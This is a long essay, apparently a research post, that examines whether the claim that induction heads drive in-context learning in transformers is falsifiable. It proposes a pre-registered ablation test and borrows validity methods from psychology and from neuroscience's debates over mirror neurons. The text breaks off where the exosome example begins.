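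In the literature as a whole, all three behaviours count as induction, but under the 2022 definition a head must pass the literal test. The charge therefore combines a claim from one paper with definitions from several others.

The best defence of the claim is that fuzzy matching was part of it from the start. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) included fuzzy matching in its hypothesis before anyone had removed induction heads from a large model. A defender who appeals to fuzzy matching now is therefore repeating the original claim, not broadening it to avoid counterevidence. Even task-level induction has some basis in the 2022 paper, which named the heads by analogy with inductive reasoning and described the abstract behaviour as finding something similar and completing the sequence "in analogy". The paper also said that one might think of its pattern-matching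 head as learning a simple function in context.

Appealing to the original wording of the 2022 hypothesis is a good answer to the accusation of changing the claim after the fact, but it does not make the claim testable. Popper thought that Freud's and Adler's theories were untestable from the start, even without later revisions to protect them. A hypothesis that mentions similarity without saying how to measure it has the same weakness from the day it is published. Anyone who appeals to the original wording also has to accept its requirement that the circuits have the same mechanism as the two-layer one, or a similar mechanism.

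The claim that any head that matters for in-context learning shows one of these behaviours is empirical under a fixed definition, and it is probably false. For example, a head could spread its attention evenly over a text, detect that most of it is in French, and raise the logits of French words. This head would contribute to in-context learning by making later tokens easier to predict, but it would do no matching. The small model that Minegishi and colleagues trained provides a real example, because for a time it used the labels in its prompt without matching them to items.

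If a defender counts the French-detecting head as doing induction because it infers a task, writing French, then every other use of context is induction too. The premise is certain only if induction is defined this loosely, or if a head's own attention can define what counts as similar, which would make every head a fuzzy induction head.

No ablation can count against the claim if every head that matters for in-context learning counts as an induction head. A transformer can use its context only through attention heads, so removing every head that matters will destroy in-context learning. That result would only confirm a fact about the architecture and would provide no evidence about induction.

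The 2022 hypothesis can therefore be falsified if one keeps the restrictions that Olsson and colleagues placed on it and specifies a measure of similarity, but the loosest version of the claim cannot.

### "Some" and "most"

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it. The second claim rules out much more than the first.

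The claim that induction heads drive some in-context learning is very hard to refute, because natural text is full of repeated names and phrases, which induction heads help to predict. To refute it, an experimenter would have to show that removing all the induction heads makes no difference on any text, or that the heads always harm prediction on some texts as much as they help it on others.

Suppose that induction heads lower the loss on the 500th token by 2 nats in one of every 100 texts, and have no effect on the 500th token in the other texts or on the 50th token in any text. They would then account for 0.02 nats of the average difference in loss between the two tokens, or 5% if the whole difference is 0.4 nats. The claim that they contribute some in-context learning would be true, but the claim that they contribute most of it would be false. The same measurement tests both claims, but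 only the claim about most in-context learning could easily have turned out either way.

Evidence that induction heads drive some in-context learning can easily be mistaken for evidence that they drive most of it. A study that removes induction heads and finds a statistically significant drop in in-context learning supports the weaker claim. It supports the stronger claim only if the drop exceeds half of what the model gains from its context.

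"Most" also needs a definition, since the losses from removing different components can add up to more than 100%. One could measure how much in-context learning disappears without the induction heads, or how much remains when the model can use its context only through them. Singh and colleagues did the second on a small scale by switching off all but one head in a layer. The two measures can disagree. If induction heads and FV heads can each do a task alone, removing the induction heads has little effect, but keeping only them preserves the model's ability to do the task. If the task needs both kinds, removing the induction heads eliminates that ability, and so does keeping only them.

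Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against inferring one of these conclusions from the other. An intervention on a component that changes a model's behaviour does not show that the component is the only route to that behaviour or is necessary for it. A study of whether induction heads account for most in-context learning should therefore report both figures.

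### When FV heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt's finding that FV heads matter more than induction heads counts against one version of the claim but is compatible with another.

Applied to few-shot learning, the literal version implies that removing the heads that match and copy identical tokens would destroy most of a model's few-shot ability. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing these heads while sparing the strongest function vector (FV) heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, so the literal version is false for those models and tasks.

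Now suppose that a defender reasons as follows:

1. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training.
2. FV heads are therefore induction heads that have developed further.
3. FV heads drive few-shot learning.
4. So induction heads drive few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt's finding now counts as support for the claim. If they had found that ordinary induction heads mattered more, that would also have supported it. The claim now has the feature Popper disliked in Adler's psychology, which was confirmed both by a man who drowns a child and by a man who saves one.

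The step from the first statement to the second is weak. A head that used to do induction may do something else by the end of training, so evidence about what it does then is not evidence about what induction heads do. Yin and Steinhardt avoid this mistake by treating the two kinds of head as distinct and offering the link between them only as a conjecture.

Lakatos would still allow a defender to reclassify FV heads if this led to new predictions that came true. It does lead to some:

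- **FV heads should not develop normally without induction heads.** Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training. HAPAX came close to such a test, and FV heads developed anyway, although a few weak induction heads remained.
- **FV heads that do little induction should matter less.** But removing such heads still did substantial harm, although many of them may have done some induction.
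- **Heads should change from induction to FV in other model families.** Yin and Steinhardt followed the change at only eight checkpoints, in seven models that all belong to the Pythia family.

In Lakatos's terms, the reclassification is theoretically progressive because it makes new predictions, but the two that researchers have examined have not clearly come true. The early induction scores of FV heads cannot count as a success, because the conjecture was meant to explain them.

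### What each version rules out

The table gives a result that each version rules out. "Most" means more than half of what a model gains from its context.

| Version | When induction heads are needed | Forbidden result | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | In the finished model | Most in-context learning survives without the heads that match and copy identical tokens | Yes, on few-shot tasks in several models with over a billion parameters, if FV heads stay in place. No, on Llama-3-8B's repetition task |
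| Literal | During training | In-context learning develops normally although few such heads form | Yes, for tasks that do not require copying. No, for most tasks that do |
| Fuzzy, with a fixed measure of similarity | In the finished model | Most in-context learning survives without the heads that match similar tokens | Not tested |
| Fuzzy, with a fixed measure of similarity | During training | In-context learning develops normally in a model that cannot gain from fuzzy copying | Unclear. The stricter HAPAX model had lower average scores but translated better, and there was no random control |
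| Task-level | In the finished model | Most few-shot learning survives without the heads that encode the task | Not so far. Removing FV heads does substantial harm |
| Task-level | During training | Few-shot learning develops although no such heads form | Yes, in small networks on one artificial task. Not in a language model |
| Fuzzy, with any similarity that fits | Either | None | Impossible |

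The results refute general claims about few-shot learning, but induction heads could still be essential whenever the answer is in the prompt. The token-loss difference, a separate measure, depends more on induction heads than on FV heads in all but the smallest models, but this does not establish whether induction heads account for more than half of it.

The task-level version of the claim has survived in finished models partly because researchers select FV heads that improve few-shot answers. The claim rules out little unless they select the heads by some other property, such as whether the heads carry information about the task on prompts where the model doesn't have to answer.

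Nobody has directly tested whether fuzzy induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, drive in-context learning in fully trained models, though this is the version of the claim closest to what Olsson and colleagues proposed. Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token, but only in heads that scored highly on literal matching. This would have excluded any head that matches similar words but fails on random tokens.

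### A test for the fuzzy version

In a fair test, researchers would set the measure of similarity, the list of heads and the threshold before seeing any ablation results.

The researchers measure word similarity with ratings from people, so that the measure does not depend on the model being tested. They set one cut-off for similar pairs, such as "couch" and "sofa", and another for unrelated pairs, such as "pepper" and "sofa".

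**Fix the list of heads.** They write sequences of otherwise unrelated words in which "couch violin" appears early and "sofa" comes last. A fuzzy induction head should attend from "sofa" to "violin". They then replace "couch" with "pepper" and measure the change:

fuzzy score = attention to "violin" after "couch" − attention to "violin" after "pepper"

For example, a head that gives "violin" 0.60 of its attention in the first case and 0.05 in the second scores 0.55. A head that always attends a fixed distance back scores zero, as does one that attends to "violin" regardless of context. To qualify, a head must also raise the logit of "violin" or of a word rated as similar to it. The researchers repeat this with many word pairs and publish the list of heads that pass a stated cut-off.

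**Fix the threshold.** On a new set of few-shot tasks, they measure the accuracy of the intact model with correct examples, and again with the answers in the examples shuffled. The difference is what the model gains from the correct pairing of questions and answers. They then replace the outputs of all the listed heads with averages and compare the resulting accuracy with the midpoint:

midpoint = (accuracy with correct examples + accuracy with shuffled examples) ÷ 2

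If the model scores 80% with correct examples and 20% with shuffled ones, the midpoint is 50%. If it scores 35% with its induction heads ablated, it has lost most of its few-shot learning, as the fuzzy version predicts. If it scores 65%, the fuzzy version is false for that model and those tasks.

**Fix the number of prompts.** Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that researchers should state which inputs, interventions and score a claim is about, because changing any of these changes the claim. The paper also gives formulas for how many trials a test needs. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest is:

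n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here n is the number of trials, δ is the accepted risk of error and ε is the margin. To use it, the researchers can give each prompt the score

y = (f + s − 2a + 2) ÷ 4

where f, s and a are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They stand for the intact model with correct examples, the intact model with shuffled examples, and the ablated model with correct examples. The average of y is above 0.5 exactly when the ablated model's accuracy is below the midpoint. Locating that accuracy to within 5 percentage points of its true distance from the midpoint means a margin of 0.025 in y. With a 5% risk of error, this takes about 2,950 prompts.

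That number is valid only if the researchers choose it in advance. If they keep checking the results and stop once they look favorable, they will find support too often. Asiaee gives a simple method that allows continual checking, which would need about 19,100 prompts here. A more refined method cut the number required by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

Two controls would deal with most of Duhem's problem. The first is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* did for literal induction heads. If accuracy then also falls below the midpoint, the ablation is too destructive to reveal anything about induction. The second is to check that the ablated model can no longer complete fuzzy pairs made from new words. If it still can, the list missed some heads or other heads have taken over, and the researchers should extend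 the list before they look at the few-shot results.

Some heads on the list may also be function vector (FV) heads, so the researchers should repeat the test, leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that follow a similar word. If in-context learning gets much worse when the heads are removed but barely changes when this attention is blocked, the model was probably using those heads for something other than induction.

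A defender could still object that human ratings miss similarities that the model uses, such as two words playing the same role in a sentence. But the defender would have to name a better measure and predict the result on new prompts. This would be a legitimate change to Lakatos's protective belt, because the revised claim could also fail.

### How common the problem is

Few researchers in this field seem to state what would count against their claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers on the internal workings of models. They looked for the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal conclusion, such as the assumption that an ablation does not activate a backup circuit. No paper contained what they class as a falsifiability test, three partly examined how their conclusions depended on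 such assumptions, and seven did neither. Five of the ten treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true.

Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the figures do not estimate how common the problem is in the whole field. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on such assumptions, but they read only abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have seen one in the main text. The coders counted 19 to 26 papers that used a measure of success in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

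The 2022 study of induction heads would have compared well with the ten papers, which do not include it. In their smeared-key experiment, Olsson and colleagues described a result that would have counted against the strong version of their claim, and they set out a rival explanation. They did not do the same for fuzzy induction in large models. Lin and Liu recommend that authors test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it. For fuzzy induction, the measure of similarity would be one such assumption.

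Joshi and colleagues studied a related problem, which is whether researchers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They used three levels of causal evidence:

| Level | What the evidence shows | Example for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Two things occur together | The heads form when the token-loss difference jumps |
| Intervention | Changing one thing changes another | Ablating the heads reduces accuracy |
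| Counterfactual | What would have happened in a particular case, or that nothing else could have produced the result | The heads are *the* mechanism |

Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims in 50 papers used wording from a higher level than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as claims of uniqueness. In papers that set out to find circuits, the average rate was 64%. Language models did most of the coding, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result is about wording and does not show that the findings are untrustworthy.

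An overstated claim can still be testable. Popper preferred bold claims because they rule out more. The claim that induction heads perform most in-context learning in every large model goes far beyond the evidence, but a single well-tested counterexample could refute it. The weaker claim that they play a role in in-context learning is well supported but almost impossible to refute.

The audit also ignored hedges when it ranked a claim, so "may encode" ranked as high as "encodes". By that rule, the 2022 statement that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism" for most in-context learning would rank at the top level, while most of the evidence for it in large models was at the lowest. Olsson and colleagues stated that gap, unlike the later papers that drop the "might".

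## How psychology checks that a measure captures its concept

A test of fuzzy induction is only as good as the score that decides which heads count as induction heads. Psychologists face the same problem with traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which they can't observe directly and infer from tests. They have ways to check whether a test measures the trait it is named after, and researchers can use the same checks on attention heads, with heads in place of people.

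### One name for each measurement

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations scientists use to measure it. Philosophers call this view operationalism. Laying a ruler along a table and calculating the distance to a star from its light are different operations, so under this view they strictly define two concepts, which should have two names.

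An operationalist would treat prefix matching on random tokens as one concept and the trace of the QK eigenvalues as another. That would make it hard to accidentally apply a claim about one to the other. But it would also rule out the reasonable question of whether the random-token test misses some induction heads, because an induction head would be defined as whatever the test selects.

Bridgman's rule of giving every measurement its own name guards against what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Edward Thorndike warned of it in 1904. But the rule encourages the opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, which is to assume that two things differ because their names do. Truman Kelley named this fallacy in 1927. He thought that tests of "intelligence" and tests of "achievement" largely measured the same thing.

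Research on induction heads sometimes uses one name for different things and different names for what may be the same thing. Token heads and concept heads are both called induction heads, but ablating each kind in Llama-2 damages different abilities, so evidence about one kind is not evidence about the other. Symbolic induction heads and function vector (FV) heads have different names but seem to be essentially the same heads. A study that compared them as rival explanations of in-context learning might be comparing one group of heads with itself.

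### The network of predictions behind a concept

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, disagreed with Bridgman. They argued that a concept gets its meaning from all the laws it appears in, not from any single measurement. They called this system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect the concept to other concepts, but at least some must connect it to things people can observe.

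Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further results help to decide:

| Scores on the test compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency after painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
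| An established anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible |

If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with career aims, and they don't. None of these results defines anxiety, but together they are good evidence that the test measures it.

A better measure can also replace a concept's first one. People originally judged temperature by touch. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more consistent results, and a theory of moving particles eventually explained why they worked. People now trust a thermometer reading even when an object feels warmer. A better measure of induction could likewise one day take precedence over the random-token test, but it would first have to agree with that test in most cases and then predict things that the test can't.

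People can use the network to settle an argument only if they accept the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test picks up repressed hostility will convince the second psychologist that the test measures aggressiveness, and the first that it doesn't. People can disagree in the same way about whether a head that translates but can't copy random tokens is an induction head.

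When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the concept, the theory around the concept is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. A researcher may respond by changing the theory, for example by splitting anxiety into several types. But they consider any such change a redefinition of the concept, and they want researchers to test the new version on fresh data, normally before publishing it. This is stricter than Lakatos's standard, which allows a revised theory's successful predictions to come later. It would apply to anyone who reclassifies FV heads as induction heads.

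They also thought that validity comes in degrees. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is irrelevant to creativity as defined. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task, then tentatively at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

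### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had widened over several decades, a process he called concept creep. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. He distinguished horizontal creep, in which a concept extends to new kinds of case, from vertical creep, in which it extends to milder ones. "Bullying" first meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The concept later extended horizontally to behavior in offices and online, and vertically to single acts.

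The term "induction head" has widened both horizontally and vertically. It widened horizontally when it was extended from identical tokens to meanings and abstract roles. Dropping the copying requirement, or accepting a prefix-matching score of 0.3, widens it vertically, because heads can then qualify with weaker versions of the same behaviour. The vertical changes are easier to overlook because a paper can make them and still describe induction heads in exactly the same words used in 2022.

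In "Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment" (2016), Mina Cikara replied to Haslam that wider concepts can empower groups whose mistreatment had gone unrecognised. The moral side of that debate has no counterpart here, but her reply contains the more general point that a concept may widen because people have noticed something real that the old one left out. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, had good reason to look beyond single tokens when they studied translation. Widening becomes a problem when evidence for the old meaning is treated as evidence for the new one. The 2022 ablations tested heads in small models, so they can't support a claim about symbolic roles in a 70-billion-parameter model.

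### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of Cronbach and Meehl's idea into a practical check. They pointed out that every score reflects both the trait and the method that measures it. In one dataset, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on the children's general impressions of each other than on courtesy in particular. Animal experiments had the same problem. Hunger and thirst, both measured by activity in a running wheel, correlated 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a second test.

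To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each, and then correlate everything with everything. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with data that Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, published in 1936. The two traits are social intelligence (S) and mental alertness (M), and the three methods are subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. Bold marks the correlations between two measures of the same trait:

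| | S, memory | M, memory | S, comprehension | M, comprehension | S, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, memory | 0.31 | | | | |
| S, comprehension | **0.30** | 0.31 | | | |
| M, comprehension | 0.29 | **0.38** | 0.48 | | |
| S, vocabulary | **0.23** | 0.35 | **0.31** | 0.35 | |
| M, vocabulary | 0.30 | **0.58** | 0.40 | **0.48** | 0.47 |

The bold figures should meet these conditions:

1. They should be clearly above zero. This is convergent evidence, since different methods agree about the trait.
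2. They should be higher than correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

The last two provide discriminant evidence that the trait is distinct from others. Campbell and Fiske add a fourth condition, that the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this properly takes at least three traits.

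On average, the measures of mental alertness correlate 0.48 with each other, compared with 0.42 for different traits measured by the same method and 0.33 for different traits measured by different methods. The measures of social intelligence correlate only 0.28 with each other, which is less than they correlate with measures of mental alertness, so the test gives no reason to think that social intelligence is a separate ability. A researcher who checked only for convergence would have found three positive correlations and might have been satisfied.

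Campbell and Fiske explicitly depart from Bridgman by asking for at least two measures of each concept, as different as possible, and treating the concept as what those measures have in common. If the measures disagree, one or more of them may be bad, or the trait may not be a single thing. Discriminant evidence is never complete, because it shows only that a trait differs from the other traits someone thought to measure.

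Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Filling in the matrix for induction heads

The 2022 definition of an induction head combines two properties that can serve as the traits, namely matching and copying. They are distinct, because Olsson and colleagues note that transformers contain many copying heads, of which induction heads are only a subset. The two methods are the behavioural scores and the eigenvalue measures taken from the weights. For small attention-only models, the matrix looks like this:

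| | Matching, behaviour | Copying, behaviour | Matching, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, behaviour | Positive | | |
| Matching, weights | **"Correlates well"** | Not reported | |
| Copying, weights | Not reported | **"Correlates well"** | Not reported |

Olsson and colleagues plot the three known relationships and describe them without giving coefficients. They add that heads with positive prefix-matching scores are more likely to have positive copying scores, especially at the top of the range. They also say the scores separate heads less sharply in full-scale models.

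The convergent cells are filled, but most of the discriminant ones are empty. This matters because a small model may have a few heads that score highly on everything. The trace of the QK eigenvalues would then correlate equally well with prefix matching and copying, so its correlation with prefix matching would not show that it measures matching in particular. The researchers already had all four scores for these heads, so filling the empty cells would have taken little extra work.

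In larger models, the evidence comes from separate studies:

| Scores compared | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching and copying | 7 heads in the top 5% on both; chance alone would give 2 or 3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Prefix matching and ρ, from the weights | −0.55 to −0.74 | Four, up to 7 billion parameters |
| Prefix matching and FV | Positive | Most of 12, up to 7 billion |
| Prefix matching and symbolic induction | 0.13 | Llama-3 70B |
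| Symbolic induction and FV | 0.82 | Llama-3 70B |
| Copying single tokens and copying whole words | None or negative | Four, 7 or 8 billion |

None of these researchers reports how the FV score relates to the 2022 copying score or to any score computed from weights. The rows can't be combined into one matrix, because that would require every score for the same heads.

The squared correlations with ρ range from 0.30 to 0.55, so the two rankings of heads share roughly a third to a half of their variation. That is respectable agreement for such different methods, but ρ reflects how much a head depends on position and is not specific to induction heads.

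The comparison between prefix matching and FV scores is flawed by Campbell and Fiske's standards because the two scores differ in both trait and method. Prefix matching is based on attention to random tokens, while the FV score is based on the effect of a head's output on few-shot answers. When the scores conflict for a head, nobody can tell whether the difference in trait or the difference in method is responsible. The correlation of 0.13 between prefix matching and symbolic induction is hard to interpret for the same reason.

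Feucht and colleagues' result is more informative because they scored both kinds of copying by the same method, which usually raises correlations, and still found either no correlation or a negative one. This is strong discriminant evidence that token heads and concept heads are distinct. The 0.82 correlation between symbolic induction and FV head scores warrants more caution, because both scores come from inserting a head's output into another prompt, and this shared method may account for part of the agreement.

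A better matrix would therefore score every head in one large model for literal induction, fuzzy induction and task encoding. Each property would get two scores, one based on what the head represents or attends to and one based on the effect of its output. If the two measures of fuzzy induction agreed with each other no better than with the measures of task encoding, they would not show that fuzzy induction is distinct from task encoding, the same problem that measures of social intelligence had in 1936.

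### The Mechanistic Validity case study

A website called Mechanistic Validity applies these ideas to claims about the internal workings of neural networks. Its home page names no authors, and its overview of the framework was last updated on 16 May 2026. The framework groups about 27 criteria under five types of validity and treats a claim as only as strong as the weakest of the five. The site's *Case Study* rates the construct validity of induction heads "strong" and their overall status "triangulated", and its index of case studies calls them "the gold standard in real models".

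The case study includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but its cells contain "High", "Low" or a question mark instead of measured correlations. Its two traits are "induction" and "non-induction". If non-induction means a low induction score, the second trait is just the first reversed, and comparing them provides no discriminant evidence. A real second trait would be something like task encoding, which a head might have with or without induction.

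The matrix lists the agreement between its two methods, the copying score and the attention pattern, as "High". But the two measure different properties, which is why the 2022 definition requires both. The site's guidance recommends checking agreement by dividing the number of components that both methods select by the number that at least one selects. A result above 0.6 counts as strong, and one below 0.3 counts as a warning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 95 heads are in the top 5% on at least one of the two scores but only 7 on both, which gives 0.07.

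Several other entries don't match the research. The case study cites only the 2022 paper for its account of induction heads:

| Entry in the case study | What researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Path patching shows that the two-head path is sufficient | Olsson and colleagues used ablation, weight analysis and a changed architecture, but not path patching |
| Induction heads account for about 95% of in-context learning in two-layer models | Olsson and colleagues write "almost all" for small attention-only models, without a percentage |
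| Copying scores fall into two clear groups with a natural threshold | Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum, with a subset far above chance |
| The mechanism has exactly two parts and no redundancy | Singh and colleagues found redundant heads in both layers of a small model |
| The phase change recurs across independent training runs | Olsson and colleagues saw it in many different models, but trained each only once |

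Path patching means replacing a model's activations only along chosen connections between components, to see which connections carry an effect. It is the case study's main evidence that the full chain from input to output is "verified". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) applies the method to induction heads but uses it to refine the standard explanation, which suggests that the simple version was incomplete. Redwood's causal scrubbing results also suggest this.

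The case study also rates induction heads as passing on falsifiability. It gives two predictions: that the heads attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and that this pattern is absent or diffuse when nothing repeats. The first can hardly fail, because a head that doesn't attend this way isn't an induction head by definition. Neither prediction concerns how much in-context learning the heads perform. The site's guidance also requires a metric, a threshold and a dataset, all stated in advance, and a claim without them can't be rated above "proposed", the lowest rating. The case study specifies no threshold.

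The case study gives its high rating to the claim that induction heads copy on repeated sequences. That rating is broadly fair, since ablations in several large models support the claim. The case study also gives full marks for honest scope because, it says, the original researchers claimed no more than this. But Olsson and colleagues set out to show more than literal copying. Another page on the site uses "induction heads implement in-context learning" as an example of a sentence that a measurement may or may not justify. The case study opens with nearly the same sentence but evaluates a narrower one.

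The difference is clearest in the entry on specificity. The case study lists as a strength that removing induction heads has no significant effect on tasks without repetition. But Olsson and colleagues report no separate ablations for such tasks, and Crosbie and Shutova found large drops in performance on word tasks where the item to classify shared no word with the examples. If the entry were correct, it would be good evidence that induction heads do little besides copy, and so evidence against the 2022 hypothesis.

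## How neuroscience and biology handled terms that widened

Psychologists can check whether a score measures what its name implies, but a field also has to decide what to do when a term comes to cover more than it did at first. Neuroscientists and biologists have faced this problem with mirror neurons, exosomes, functional DNA and the role of dopamine. In each case an important claim depended on a loose term, and researchers found a different remedy. All four remedies could help with induction heads, and some should work better there because researchers can read a model's weights and retrain it under changed conditions.

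### Mirror neurons: assessing one role at a time

Area F5 of the macaque brain helps control the hands and mouth. In *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) recorded the activity of 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys. Of these, 92 became active both when the monkey performed an action, such as grasping food, and when it watched someone else perform a similar one. The researchers named them mirror neurons.

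From the beginning, mirror neurons varied in how closely the action the monkey saw had to match the one it performed. Gallese and colleagues found a very strict match, including the type of grip, in about 30% of the cells. Other cells were "broadly congruent" and might fire when the monkey used a precision grip and when it saw any kind of grasp. *Mirror neurons: From origin to function* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014) describes a third group, "logically related" cells, for which the two actions differ. One of these might fire when the monkey sees a person put food in front of it and when the monkey picks the food up to eat. Some researchers call any cell that responds to both doing and seeing a mirror neuron, however different the actions are.

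The term "mirror neuron" even came to include cells that do the opposite of mirroring. In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) tested 64 cells in F5 that send signals to the spinal cord. About half changed their activity when the monkey watched a precision grip, which they called "mirror-like". But 17 of the 64 stopped firing while the monkey watched, although they fired when the monkey grasped food itself. Similarly, some attention heads find the right token and then make it less likely, and a study that measures only attention would count them as induction heads.

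Mirror neurons became famous for the claim that they explain "action understanding". On this view, a monkey or a person understands an action because seeing it activates the motor representation used to perform it. Researchers later linked the cells to empathy, language and autism, and Cook and colleagues also found papers linking them to obesity and cigarette addiction.

"Action understanding" was as loosely defined as "mirror neuron". The 1996 paper defined it as the capacity to recognise an action, tell it apart from similar ones and use this information to respond appropriately. Hickok (2009), in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, pointed out that a person who sees someone flailing their arms could recognise the movement, distinguish it from rhythmic swinging, and walk away or call for help, all without understanding what it means. The claim that induction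 heads drive in-context learning has the same weakness, since both of its main terms have several meanings.

Hickok also argued that nobody had properly tested the claim in monkeys. Disrupting F5 impairs grasping, so it should impair the perception of grasping too, but no study had reported this. Proponents had replied that such a test was not feasible, for these reasons:

- Mirror neurons occur on both sides of the brain and in more than one region.
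- Other mechanisms can also recognise actions.
- Destroying the whole mirror system would cause more general damage, which would make the result hard to interpret.

Anyone who ablates attention heads faces similar difficulties with redundancy and collateral damage. Hickok answered that if the motor system underlies understanding, even a partial disruption should impair understanding about as much as it impairs movement. His argument is not quite conclusive, because one ability might have more backup than the other. But if a disruption impairs movement much more than understanding, proponents would have to show that understanding has more backup.

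Evidence from people with brain damage was more direct. In one study of 37 patients that Hickok reviews, the ability to use objects correlated at 0.58 with the ability to recognise mimed uses of them. Yet some patients had lost the first ability and kept the second, and others showed the reverse. This pattern, which neurologists call a double dissociation, is strong evidence that neither ability requires the other. The closest equivalent for attention heads is the separation between concept heads and token heads in Llama-2.

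In another experiment, researchers retrained the mirror response. When people watch an index finger move, magnetic stimulation of the brain produces a stronger twitch than usual in their own index finger. The researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterward, watching an index finger move strengthened the twitch in the little finger instead. The training had changed the usual sign of mirroring, but presumably not the participants' understanding of which finger they were watching.

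Hickok's most useful argument for the induction debate is that defenders who make mirror neuron theory more abstract keep its conclusion but give up its explanation. Tipping a bottle over a glass can count as pouring, emptying or spilling, so a representation of the movement can't determine its meaning. A defender may say that mirror neurons represent the goal, such as filling the glass. But people can also fill a glass from a tap or by leaving it out in the rain, and a representation that covers all of these is no longer a motor representation.

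Fuzzy and task-level induction carry the same risk. Researchers know how two heads can match identical tokens. If "matching" also covers analogies and abstract roles, induction heads may account for more of in-context learning, but the two-head circuit explains less of what they do.

Researchers had recorded mirror neurons in monkeys, but they wanted to explain language and other abilities that monkeys lack. Olsson and colleagues had a similar gap between small models and large ones. Their gap is easier to close, because researchers can measure and remove any head in a large model whose weights are public. In 2014, Cook and colleagues knew of only one study that had claimed to record single mirror neurons in people.

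A decade after the height of the debate, Heyes and Catmur (2021), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, assessed the proposed roles separately:

| Proposed role of brain areas with mirror neurons | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing features of a seen action, such as the type of grip | Supported |
| Inferring what the other person intends | Not supported |
| Copying body movements | Strong evidence of a causal role |
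| Perceiving speech | The motor system helps when there is noise, but the role of mirror neurons is unclear |
| Causing autism when they malfunction | Studies looked for evidence and found none |

A similar review of induction heads could separately assess their role in repeating earlier text, choosing a label that appears in the prompt, and producing an answer that does not appear there. It could also have separate rows for token heads, concept heads and symbolic induction heads. Based on the evidence so far, the conclusions would probably differ considerably between rows.

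The 2022 hypothesis was about the majority of *all* in-context learning. If the claim is split, separate assessments can't establish a majority until someone decides how much each ability counts. The token-loss difference implicitly weights each ability by how much it lowers the average loss on ordinary text.

Researchers studying language models can also count more thoroughly than the neuroscientists did. Cook and colleagues cited proportions from earlier recordings to argue against the idea that mirror neurons represent goals. In one study, 64% of the cells preferred movements in a particular direction, and in another, 74% responded differently depending on the viewpoint, although neither direction nor viewpoint matters to the goal. These figures come from samples of a few hundred cells at most, whereas researchers can test every attention head in a language model. They could therefore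 report what share of a model's induction heads help with translation, which would be far more informative than a single example.

### Exosomes: choosing names that match the evidence

Cells release tiny membrane-bound packages called vesicles. Biologists used the name "exosome" for vesicles that form inside a compartment within the cell, which then releases them. Other vesicles bud directly from the cell's outer membrane. The name therefore described a vesicle's origin, just as "induction head" can describe a head's mechanism.

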